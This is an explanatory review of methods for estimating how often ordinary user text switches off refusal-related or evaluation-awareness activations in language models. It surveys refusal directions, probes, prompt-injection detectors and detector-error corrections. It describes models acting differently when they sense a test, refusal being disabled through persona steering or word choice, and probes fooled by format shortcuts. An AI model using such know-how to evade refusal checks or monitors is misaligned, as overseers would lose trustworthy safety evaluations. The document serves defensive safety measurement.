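# Estimating how often ordinary deployment text switches off safety-relevant internal states in language models

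## What exactly is being estimated?

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer most requests and refuse some. Refusal is linked to a pattern in the numbers a model computes while reading a request, which differ in a regular way between harmful and harmless requests. Researchers have found similar patterns for whether a model treats its input as a test. If the refusal pattern is missing, the model may comply with a request it should refuse. If the being-tested pattern is present in safety tests but missing in real use, the model may behave better in the tests than it does for users.

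The quantity being estimated is how often ordinary text, written by people who aren't trying to attack the model, suppresses the refusal pattern. Attackers can also craft text that suppresses it, but that is a separate question. Even a very small rate can matter, because a model may receive many more inputs in deployment than in training, so a behaviour too rare to show up in training can still occur in use. This argument comes from *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a paper by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment.

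Statisticians have two standard methods for estimating the probability of rare events. Importance sampling draws samples from a distribution that makes the event common, then reweights them. Multilevel splitting multiplies several larger probabilities that are each easy to estimate. No published study appears to have applied either method to this rate. Existing studies estimate related quantities, some measured from internal states and some from outputs, and the two kinds are easy to confuse.

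### From activations to a rate

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes an activation, a list of thousands of numbers that defines a point in a space with as many dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector in that space, and projecting the activation onto it gives a single number that measures how far the point lies along that direction.

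The most relevant example here is the refusal direction that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) describe in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They averaged a chat model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They repeated this for every layer and for each token position just after the instruction, then kept the difference vector that best controlled refusals. Across 13 open chat models, erasing this direction made the model refuse less, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, including, for one model, a request to list the health benefits of yoga.

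Let s(x) be the state score of an input x. It can be the projection onto such a direction at one chosen layer and position, or the output of a probe, a small classifier that reads the property from activations. A higher score means that the state is more strongly present. Whether a low score really means that the state is missing needs a check of its own. Now fix a threshold τ in advance. The off-event is s(x) ≤ τ, and the base rate is

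p = Pr[ s(x) ≤ τ ], with x drawn from D,

where D is the deployment distribution: the contexts that the model meets in real use, over a stated period and in a stated product. The form comes from Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, who ask for the probability that an input from D leads to an output with some yes-or-no property. The base rate puts a property of an activation where they have a property of the output.

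Researchers have to set the threshold τ before they see the scores. Raising τ can only raise p, so anyone who picks τ afterward can report almost any rate.

D needs the same care, because a base rate is of little use without a date and a product attached. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) drew on about 1.3 million conversations from four model deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. Most of their experiments used ChatGPT traffic from users who allow OpenAI to use their data. They left out enterprise accounts, employees, temporary chats, developers' direct access and conversations with file attachments, and they say their rates best represent the remaining traffic. They also found that rates of misbehaviour often changed more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although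 changes to system prompts complicate that comparison.

Nobody can write D down as a formula. A company can sample from D using its logs, but outsiders mostly cannot. ARC points out that a generative model's output can serve as a formally specified input distribution, so outsiders could sample from such a model as a stand-in for D. The estimate would then describe the stand-in, and applying it to real traffic would require a further argument.

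### "Off" is often correct

When someone asks for a lentil soup recipe, the refusal signal is low, as it should be. If most traffic is like this, the plain base rate at which the refusal state is off will be close to 100%, and we can learn nothing about safety from it.

The useful quantity is conditional. Write R for the event that a context calls for refusal. The conditional rate is Pr[s(x) ≤ τ | R], the share of refusal-worthy contexts on which the signal is off. The joint rate is the share of all contexts that call for refusal and also have the signal off:

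Pr[ R and s(x) ≤ τ ] = Pr[R] × Pr[ s(x) ≤ τ | R ].

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model should refuse in 1 of every 1,000 contexts, and its internal signal for refusing is off in 1 of every 500 of those. The joint rate is 1/1,000 × 1/500, or 2 in a million. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) put ChatGPT's volume at more than 2.5 billion messages a day. If each message counts as one context, the signal would be off for more than 5,000 messages a day that the model should refuse. The model may still refuse some of them, since the signal and the output are different things.

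The conditional rate describes how dependable the model is, and the joint rate describes how much exposure there is. They are easy to confuse when the available figures come from different sets of conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and it reports that a new model met the company's standard in 91% of a set of challenging conversations on self-harm and suicide. Multiplying 0.05% by the remaining 9% gives about 1 failure in 22,000 messages. This does not estimate the joint rate, because OpenAI picked the test conversations for being likely to draw out bad responses, while the 0.05% also includes messages from easy conversations. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests are not representative of average traffic. These figures measure text, but the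 same problem applies to internal states. An off-rate measured on a benchmark of deliberately difficult prompts cannot simply be multiplied by the share of harmful requests in traffic.

Whoever decides which contexts belong to R must do so without looking at the state score or at whether the model refused. Otherwise, the set will exclude the failures it is meant to count. Small labelling errors can also greatly distort the estimate. Suppose there are a million contexts at the invented rates, so that 1,000 call for refusal and the signal is off in 2 of those. An automatic labeller catches all 1,000 but also flags 1% of the harmless contexts, which adds another 9,990. If the refusal signal is low on those, as it should be, the apparent conditional rate is 91%, while the true rate is 0.2%. The distortion would probably be smaller in practice, because harmless requests that a labeller wrongly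 flags tend to look harmful and may raise the refusal signal too. Even so, the error could easily be larger than the rate being estimated.

Evaluation awareness, a model's representation that it is being tested, should by contrast be off in real use, because most users are not testing the model. An off-rate above 99% in real traffic is therefore not a defect. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a method that turns activations into readable text. It reports signs of evaluation awareness in under 1% of real conversations, compared with 26% of problems in a standard coding benchmark, though the generated explanations can be wrong.

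The goal is to compare the off-rate over deployment inputs with the off-rate over test inputs. Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 1 of 1,000 contexts when awareness is off and never when it is on. A test suite that triggers awareness on half its inputs will show half the true rate, and one that triggers it on every input will show zero. The threshold and the score are the same in each case, so these differences come only from the input distribution.

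### Which randomness?

Chance enters twice when someone uses a chatbot. One input arrives out of the many that could have, and then the model samples one answer out of the many it could have given. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two with the law of total variance. For a score A that depends on the question x and on the random seed ε of the answer,

Var[A] = Var over x of (E over ε of A) + E over x of (Var over ε of A).

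The first term is the spread between questions, after averaging over answers. The second is the spread between answers to the same question, averaged over questions.

For the base rate, the second term disappears if the score is read at the last token before the answer begins, because the score is then a fixed function of the input (apart from small numerical differences between runs). The term returns if the score is read partway through an answer, since it then also depends on the words the model has already sampled. In a conversation with several turns, the input includes the model's earlier answers.

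Published estimates of the probability of "rare behaviour" differ in what they treat as random, and this difference often gets little notice. Wu and Hilton have the model always pick its most likely next token, so only the input is random. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, fix a single prompt and estimate how often the sampled response crosses a preset score, so only the output is random. A probability of one in a million therefore means different things in the two papers, and only Wu and Hilton's version resembles a base rate.

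Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, account for both sources. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. They also define a behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold. Suppose every query in one deployment has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000, while in another, 1 query in 1,000 always produces the behaviour and the rest never do. On average, 1 in 1,000 answers shows the behaviour in both deployments. With a threshold of one half, however, the behaviour frequency is zero in the first and 1 in 1,000 in the second.

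The base rate is a share of inputs, defined by a threshold on the state score. Jones and colleagues define behaviour frequency in the same way, but with a threshold on the elicitation probability. Their other two measures, the highest elicitation probability among n queries and the chance of at least one bad output among n queries, tend to grow with n, whereas the base rate does not depend on n.

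### Tokens, turns, conversations, users

Estimating a share of inputs requires deciding what counts as one input, such as a single message or all of a user's messages in a week. This choice can change the result severalfold, as in OpenAI's estimates, though these concern the content of messages and not internal states. OpenAI estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.07% of users active in a given week but 0.01% of messages. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. The share of users is higher because a single message is enough for a user to be counted, and it would be higher over a month than over a week.

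Converting a rate per turn into a rate per conversation depends on how the events cluster. Take the invented joint rate of 2 in a million per turn, and suppose every conversation has 20 turns. If off-events occur independently across turns, about 1 conversation in 25,000 contains one. If they always fill whole conversations, the figure is 1 in 500,000. The rate per turn is the same in both cases, so the conversion requires data on clustering.

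The estimate also depends on how the scores at individual tokens determine whether a whole context counts as off. Each token position has its own score, and a long context has thousands of positions. A context could count as off when the score is low at the last position, when the average score is low, or when the score falls below the threshold at any position. The last rule will flag far more contexts than the other two, especially when contexts are long.

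Williams and colleagues sample user turns uniformly and keep the conversation up to and including the sampled message. This is a sensible unit for the base rate too, with the score read just before the answer. However, it gives long conversations more weight, since one with 50 eligible turns is 50 times as likely to enter the sample as one with a single turn. That weighting is right for estimating exposure per message, but wrong for estimating how many people ever run into the problem.

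### Why counting is not enough

The obvious way to estimate p is naive sampling: draw n contexts at random, run the model on each, and divide the number of off-events by n. The estimate is unbiased. Its standard error follows from the formula that Wang gives for any average, which for a yes-or-no event is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the error relative to the thing being estimated, and for small p that is very nearly

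relative error ≈ 1/√(np).

Here np is the expected number of off-events in the sample, so precision depends almost entirely on the number of events found rather than the number of contexts read. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 events. At a rate of one in a million, that takes about 100 million draws, each of which requires running the model over a whole context. Halving the error takes four times as many draws. The formula also assumes that draws are independent, but several turns from the same conversation are not.

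Even with looser standards of precision, estimating the probability of a rare event takes many samples. Liu and colleagues say that around a million are needed to reliably estimate a probability near 1 in 100,000. That yields about ten events and a relative error of roughly 30%.

When np falls well below one, the estimate is nearly always zero. Wu and Hilton note that the sample average then cannot be used to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has the same limit, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%.

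If the conditional rate is 1 in 500, estimating it with a relative error of 10% takes about 50,000 refusal-worthy contexts. If 1 context in 1,000 calls for refusal, finding that many by random sampling takes about 50 million contexts, the same number needed to estimate the joint rate. A fast filter could pick out likely candidates, so that the model runs on far fewer contexts. But the count would then omit the refusal-worthy requests that the filter misses, and these may well be the oddly worded ones on which the refusal signal is switched off.

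## How can one tell that such a state is off?

Every estimate of p depends on the state score s(x). If a low score doesn't mean that the state is missing, better sampling only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Nobody can observe these states directly, so researchers build a score from examples. They choose the examples, the layer, the token position and the threshold, and each choice can change which inputs count as off.

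### From examples to a score

The first step is to collect a contrast set, with one group of inputs on which the state should be present and another on which it should be absent. For refusal, these are usually harmful and harmless instructions. For evaluation awareness, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in each pair tells the model it is talking to a real user, and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator.

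The next step is to run the model on every input and record its activation a(x) at one layer and token position. With P for the group that should have the state and N for the group that should not, the difference of means is

r = (1/|P|) Σ a(x) over x in P − (1/|N|) Σ a(x) over x in N.

Dividing r by its length gives a direction r̂ of length 1, and the score is the projection s(x) = a(x) · r̂.

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands. Two harmful requests give (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average to (5, 2). Two harmless ones give (1, −1) and (3, −3), which average to (2, −2). The difference is (3, 4) and its length is 5, so r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). The harmful requests score 3.2 and 6.0, and the harmless ones −0.2 and −0.6. A threshold halfway between the group averages of 4.6 and −0.4 is 2.1. A new request with activation (2, 0.5) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6, which is below the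 threshold, so the state counts as off.

A score of zero has no special meaning here, since the harmless average is −0.4 and could have been any other number. The projection also loses information. A request with activation (6, −2.5) scores 1.6, the same as one with activation (2, 0.5), although the two activations are far apart. If the model represents part of its refusal at right angles to r̂, the score misses that part.

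Researchers usually choose the layer and position by trial. Arditi and colleagues compared their candidate directions on a further 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions to find one that controlled refusal while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) chose a different layer for each of three models, and in one of them the best layer for adding the direction was not the best for removing it.

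A poor choice of which tokens to score can hide a state that is there. In the largest model that Heidari and colleagues tested, the score at the last token separated test prompts from ordinary ones in the earliest layers but did no better than about chance after that. When they averaged the score over all tokens, the middle layers also separated the two groups.

The token position at which a score is read can also change which property it measures. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises earlier work by Zhao and colleagues, who found a harmfulness signal at the instruction and a separate refusal signal at the tokens just after it. Under some attacks, the model still represents a request as harmful but no longer refuses it. A score read at the instruction could therefore be high even when the model is about to answer the request.

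Instead of subtracting averages, researchers can train a probe. A common choice is logistic regression, which fits a vector of weights w and a constant b so that

s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · a(x) + b)))

comes out close to 1 for one group and close to 0 for the other. The result looks like a probability, but it is only a trustworthy one on inputs that resemble the training data.

### Judging the score and fixing the threshold

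The usual measure of how well a score separates two groups is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen input with the state scores higher than a randomly chosen input without it, with ties counting as half. A score that separates the groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. In the example above, the AUROC is 1 because both harmful requests score higher than both harmless ones.

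AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is useful for comparing scores, but it is less informative about rare events. An AUROC of 0.98 means that 1 in 50 such pairs is ordered wrongly. If the true conditional off-rate is 1 in 500, as in the earlier invented example, mistaken low scores could outnumber real off-events. The next section covers how to correct a rate for such mistakes.

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, chose the threshold that maximised Youden's J on one dataset and kept it for the others. Youden's J is the share of positives correctly flagged plus the share of negatives correctly cleared, minus 1. It gives the two error rates equal weight, which is a questionable default when one group is far more common than the other.

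Another option is to set τ at a percentile of normal traffic. This works for an alarm, where the aim is to limit the number of flags, but not for estimating a base rate. If τ is the score that 1% of deployment inputs fall below, the estimated base rate is 1% by construction. A better approach is to tie τ to behaviour before looking at any traffic, for example by setting it at the score where the model stops refusing most of a separate set of requests that it should refuse.

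### Shortcuts and the controls that catch them

A score can separate its two groups almost perfectly without measuring the state. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) shows how easily this happens. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. Developers train probes to flag moments when an agent has just read such text. In the standard test, the negative examples are other moments from the same attacked conversations.

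Kale and Vishwanath fitted a classifier using only seven numbers, without access to the model's activations. Four numbers described where in the conversation the moment fell, and three described the length of the prompt and of the texts returned by the agent's tools. Across six open models, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had trained on, and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. Probes on the models' activations scored 0.97 to 1.00 on the same test. The benchmark places its injections at predictable moments and they usually add text, so position and length are almost enough to detect them.

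The standard test therefore couldn't show whether a probe detected injections. Kale and Vishwanath compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the injection. The seven-number classifier's AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. The standard probes kept a median AUROC of 0.87 in familiar applications, so they had picked up a real difference between attacks and clean twins. But at their default threshold they also flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins, and 98% of harmless notices in the same formatting as an injection. When the researchers added such cases to the training data and used a simpler, regularised classifier, those figures dropped to 17% and 11%, mostly because of the added data.

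Scores for refusal face the same risk. Harmful instructions from attack benchmarks and harmless ones from general instruction sets differ in topic and vocabulary as well as in whether the model should refuse them, and a difference of means includes all of these differences. Matched pairs remedy this. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four prompts that share a topic and format. In each set, the model refuses one prompt because it can't know the answer and another because answering would be unsafe. It answers the other two, which are near-copies of the refused prompts without the reason for refusing.

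Matching removes only the shortcuts that someone thought of, so a score also needs testing in domains that weren't used to build it. Held-out examples from the same source aren't enough, because they contain the same shortcuts. In new applications, the improved injection probe raised few false alarms, but at the default threshold it caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probe. It missed more because its scores were lower overall, even though it ranked these attacks above their clean twins more reliably than the standard probe did (AUROC 0.85 against 0.78). A general drop in scores on unfamiliar text would be especially bad for estimating an off-rate, because it looks exactly like a state switching off.

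A score that passes these tests may still track something that the model represents but doesn't use. Researchers can test for this causally by shifting the activations along the direction and comparing any change in behaviour with the effect of random directions. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) give an unusually thorough example in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They took 24 pairs of words, each with one word associated with harm and a neutral word of similar length, and added each word to each of 96 prompts. The average difference in activations between the harm words and the neutral words gave them a direction. On prompts and words held out of the fitting, the harm word moved the score the expected way in 95% of cases.

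In all eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested, larger shifts along the direction changed the refusal rate more, while shifts of the same size in random directions changed it by at most 2 percentage points. Because shifts of equal size can disrupt a model to different degrees, they also enlarged the random shifts until these disturbed the model's predictions on harmless prompts as much as shifts along the direction did. The random shifts still changed the refusal rate less.

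Causal tests use shifts that an experimenter imposes, but a rare low score in real text may have some other cause. An extra check that takes little compute is to sample several answers to each of the lowest-scoring inputs and see whether the model still refuses.

### Why one low projection may not mean that refusal is disabled

Defining "off" as a low projection onto a single refusal direction has become hard to defend because of work that followed a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues. That paper reported that one direction controls refusal in models of up to 72 billion parameters, which made the definition look natural.

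*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal, and it found such cones in every model tested. A cone here is the set of directions one gets by adding non-negative amounts of several perpendicular vectors. A model with a low reading along one direction may therefore still represent refusal along others.

Different kinds of refusal also point in different directions. Joad and colleagues compared 11 categories, ranging from help with crimes to questions that lack necessary information. The cosine between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. In the two-number example, suppose a refusal moves the activation 5 units from the harmless average, along a direction whose cosine with r̂ is 0.5. The score rises by only 2.5, from −0.4 to 2.1. This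 doesn't exceed the threshold, so the refusal state counts as off even though the model is about to refuse.

Joad and colleagues also found evidence for the simpler picture. Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. They traced this to a core of internal features that the categories share. Removing a direction was more selective. Without the safety direction, the models largely stopped refusing on safety grounds, but they still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. So the 2024 finding holds up fairly well as a claim about control, but it doesn't follow that every refusal shows up clearly on the direction that controls it.

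Results from Son and colleagues' matched prompts suggest building the contrast set from safety refusals rather than knowledge refusals ("I don't know"). The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine of about 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A score built on knowledge refusals would therefore be a poor guide to safety. A score built on safety refusals will probably also rise when the model merely lacks an answer. Son and colleagues kept only prompts on which all six of their models behaved as intended, so results may be less clear for borderline requests.

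Words unrelated to the request can also affect whether a model refuses. Zhang and colleagues took harmful prompts that all eight models had answered and added one unrelated word associated with harm. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. Some harmless words lower both the score and the refusal rate. Because the refusal rate falls with the score, these low scores are not measurement errors. Users vary their vocabulary all the time, so this is one plausible way for everyday text to weaken the refusal state.

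A score can also be high while refusal fails. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, shifted two models' activations towards a compliant persona. In one model, the refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. Cancelling the persona shift at a late layer brought it back to 96.8%, while cancelling a random direction at a late layer left it at 1.6%. Strengthening the refusal signal early in the network didn't restore refusal, but strengthening it late partly did. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts after the model computes the refusal signal. If they are right, a score measured before the persona acts could look normal in a model that no longer refuses.

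This result warrants caution. More than half of the first model's answers under the persona shift were incoherent or otherwise degenerate, and refusals fell less in the second model, from 69.0% to 31.9%. The researchers also imposed the persona from outside, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary text has the same effect.

A more defensible definition of an off-event for refusal would require several scores, from different categories of refusal and different layers, to all be low. This would lower the estimated rate but still miss failures further downstream. A later section covers how often an off state leads to a harmful answer.

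### Evaluation awareness has no answer key

Refusal is visible in the output, but a model can represent its input as a test without mentioning it. Asking the model isn't a reliable check, because the question itself hints that this is a test. Nguyen and colleagues therefore looked at activations, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They built their preferred probe from pairs that contain the same question about whether the model is being evaluated and differ only in the answer, yes or no. The probe's direction is the difference between the average activations at the two answers.

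The probe reached an AUROC of 0.816 on questions designed to test whether a model can distinguish testing from deployment. Random directions scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584 and a count of special characters 0.598. A probe trained on yes and no answers without the context scored 0.682, more than halfway from chance to the main probe's score. The researchers used the same questions to pick the best of 80 layers, which tends to inflate the main probe's score. Across four sets of deception tests, the main probe classified between 37% and 100% of the prompts as tests. It also reacted to some real users' maths questions, which look much like benchmark problems.

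A serious problem is that a probe may detect a prompt's format rather than its purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, rewrote ordinary user questions in benchmark formats, such as multiple choice. A probe trained in the standard way, to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chats, classified 94.5% of the rewritten questions as evaluation, but none of a set of evaluation prompts written conversationally. Training on all four combinations of format and purpose cut the first figure to 7.2% and raised the second to 100%.

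But the repaired probe may have found a new shortcut. All the conversational test prompts came from one dialogue dataset, which Devbunova calls an approximation, so the probe could have learned to recognise that dataset. It also classified none of the prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks as evaluation, which is unexpected for a probe meant to detect tests.

Other measures of evaluation awareness weaken under the same control. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had open models classify conversations as tests or real use. The best AUROC was 0.714 on standard transcripts and 0.622 when format no longer revealed the answer. They also compared measures based on classification, behaviour and internal signals, and only 1 of 15 correlations was statistically significant. A model's off-rate could therefore be high on one measure and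 low on another.

Heidari and colleagues found a similar gap. Their direction separated tests from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer in all six models, and pushing activations towards its evaluation side made models more likely to mention being tested. But a prompt's score on this direction barely correlated with what the models wrote about being tested (below 0.19 in every model). The low correlation is limited evidence of a mismatch, because all the prompts in that comparison were tests and at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, which left little variation to correlate.

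### Turning activations into text

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe activations in words without requiring anyone to choose a direction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The first writes a short description of a single activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both start from the model under study and are first trained on text summaries, which makes the descriptions readable. Reinforcement learning then rewards the first model for descriptions that let the second rebuild the activation h as ĥ with a small squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². The trained pairs recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

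To measure evaluation awareness, the researchers take 50 random tokens from a model's response, generate a description for each, and have another model check whether any description refers to a test. If at least one does, they count the whole conversation as showing evaluation awareness. The readings therefore depend on the sampled response as well as the input.

The descriptions often contain confabulations, meaning confident claims that are false. For instance, a description of a passage on Korean history named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes are more reliable than specific details, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. A reader can check a claim about the input against the input, but nobody can check a claim that the model suspects a test, because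 there is no independent record of what the model represents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether the measure changes when it should. It was generally higher on evaluations than on real use, and it exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never mentioned a test. It rose and fell as expected when they shifted the model's activations towards or away from evaluation awareness. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although some of the differences were within the noise.

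These checks support the direction of changes in the measure, but not its absolute values. In a sample of 50 internal coding conversations, the method flagged 2, both about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this 4% as a rough noise floor, but with so few conversations, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%. The any-of-50 rule also magnifies small errors. If 1 description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, about 5% of conversations would count as aware. The method can also miss real awareness. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, it found less awareness than the model stated outright, apparently because 50 tokens were too small a sample of a very long response.

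Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions. That would suit a comparison between safety tests and real use, as long as the method makes errors at similar rates on both. Using it to look for rare events would take a lot of computation, though. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so 50 of them require generating about 25,000 tokens per conversation, while a projection takes only one dot product once the model has read the input.

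## How does scanning real conversations estimate the rate?

Scanning is naive sampling applied to a log of real conversations. A developer draws n contexts uniformly from the log, scores each one just before the answer would begin, and counts the off-events. Reviewers then label some of the contexts using a slower, more reliable method to find out how often the score is wrong.

Scoring adds so little delay that a developer could score traffic while serving it. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) found that capturing one layer's activations in a model with 7 billion parameters added no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time, and 0.067% when it handled eight together. Labelling takes much more work, because a person or a strong model has to read the whole context and judge whether it calls for refusal. The labeller may also need several sampled answers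 to see whether the model refuses.

### The interval around a count

If the contexts are independent draws, the number of off-events k follows a binomial distribution. The textbook 95% interval for the rate is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), with p̂ = k/n.

For 10 events in a million contexts, this gives 3.8 to 16.2 per million. The formula assumes that the error in p̂ is roughly normal, which is a poor assumption when k is small. With no events, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the rate is certainly zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which such intervals were too narrow on small benchmarks. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. A scan of a million contexts has a similar problem if it finds only 10 events.

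Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every rate p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate p̂, with the standard error calculated from p instead of p̂. For 10 events in a million, it runs from 5.4 to 18.4 per million. The Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all rates as equally likely, is almost identical at 5.5 to 18.4.

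When a scan finds nothing, there is a simple upper limit. If the true rate is p, the chance of no events in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

where the 3 comes from −ln 0.05 = 2.996. This is the rule of three. No events in a million independent draws bounds the rate at about 3 in a million with 95% confidence. If the rate were any higher, a scan of that size would find at least one event more than 95% of the time. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same limit for small clinical trials, and drug regulators require the 3/n version for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

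A 95% limit may be too weak when the stakes are high. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator would require at least 9,204 failure-free tests if the harm rate of concern is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. Both numbers are about three times what the rule of three requires.

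The rule of three also assumes that someone will notice a single occurrence. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch a new kind of misbehaviour only after ten occurrences, and they allowed for ten kinds at once. With about 700,000 samples, they could rule out rates above roughly 1 in 35,000, whereas the rule of three would give a limit of 1 in 230,000.

### Correcting for an imperfect detector

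A computer can check without error whether a score is below τ, but it is harder to tell whether the state is really off in a context where it should be on. Suppose a detector flags a context when a classifier judges that the context calls for refusal but the refusal score is below τ. Let f be the share of contexts that the detector flags, and π the share that are real events according to the slower check. The detector's sensitivity, Se, is the share of real events that it flags. Its specificity, Sp, is the share of other contexts that it does not flag.

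Flags come from real events and from false alarms, so

f = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π).

Collecting the terms in π gives f = π(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), and therefore

π = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. The denominator is Youden's J from the previous section. If J is zero, the detector flags events and non-events at the same rate, so f contains no information about π.

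Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, sensitivity is 90% and specificity is 99.9%. A million contexts then contain 100 events, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,900, which is about 1,000 false alarms. The total is about 1,090 flagged contexts, or 0.109%, and only 8% of the flags are right. Using the flagged share as the estimate would overstate the true rate elevenfold. The correction gives (0.00109 − 0.001)/0.899 = 0.0001, which is the true rate.

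A specificity of 99.9% is hard to reach. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports that a classifier using the language model Kimi K3 flagged 23 of 3,846 harmless records (0.6%), with a threshold chosen to flag at most 1%. At that false-alarm rate, if real events occurred in 1 of 10,000 records, there would be about 60 false alarms for every real event.

The correction works in the example because the specificity is known exactly. If an audit put it at 99.91% instead of 99.9%, the corrected rate would double to 2.1 in 10,000. At 99.89%, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that an estimate below zero means the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed share of flags.

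They also give the variance of the estimate when sensitivity comes from m labelled events and specificity from r labelled non-events:

Var = [ f(1 − f)/n + Se(1 − Se)π²/m + Sp(1 − Sp)(1 − π)²/r ] / J².

When events are rare, π² is tiny and the middle term is close to zero, so uncertainty about specificity matters far more than uncertainty about sensitivity. Even at ordinary disease rates, uncertainty about specificity can account for most of the variance. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance came from the specificity term, because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV.

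In the 1-in-10,000 example, reducing the standard error due to specificity alone to a tenth of the rate would take about 12 million labelled non-events. Labelling a million random contexts would give the same precision without a detector, because about 100 of them would be events. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the correction to AI systems that grade other models' answers, and shortens the interval by choosing how to divide the labels between positives and negatives. In this example, the best split is roughly a thousand non-events for every event, but using it barely reduces the total number of labels needed.

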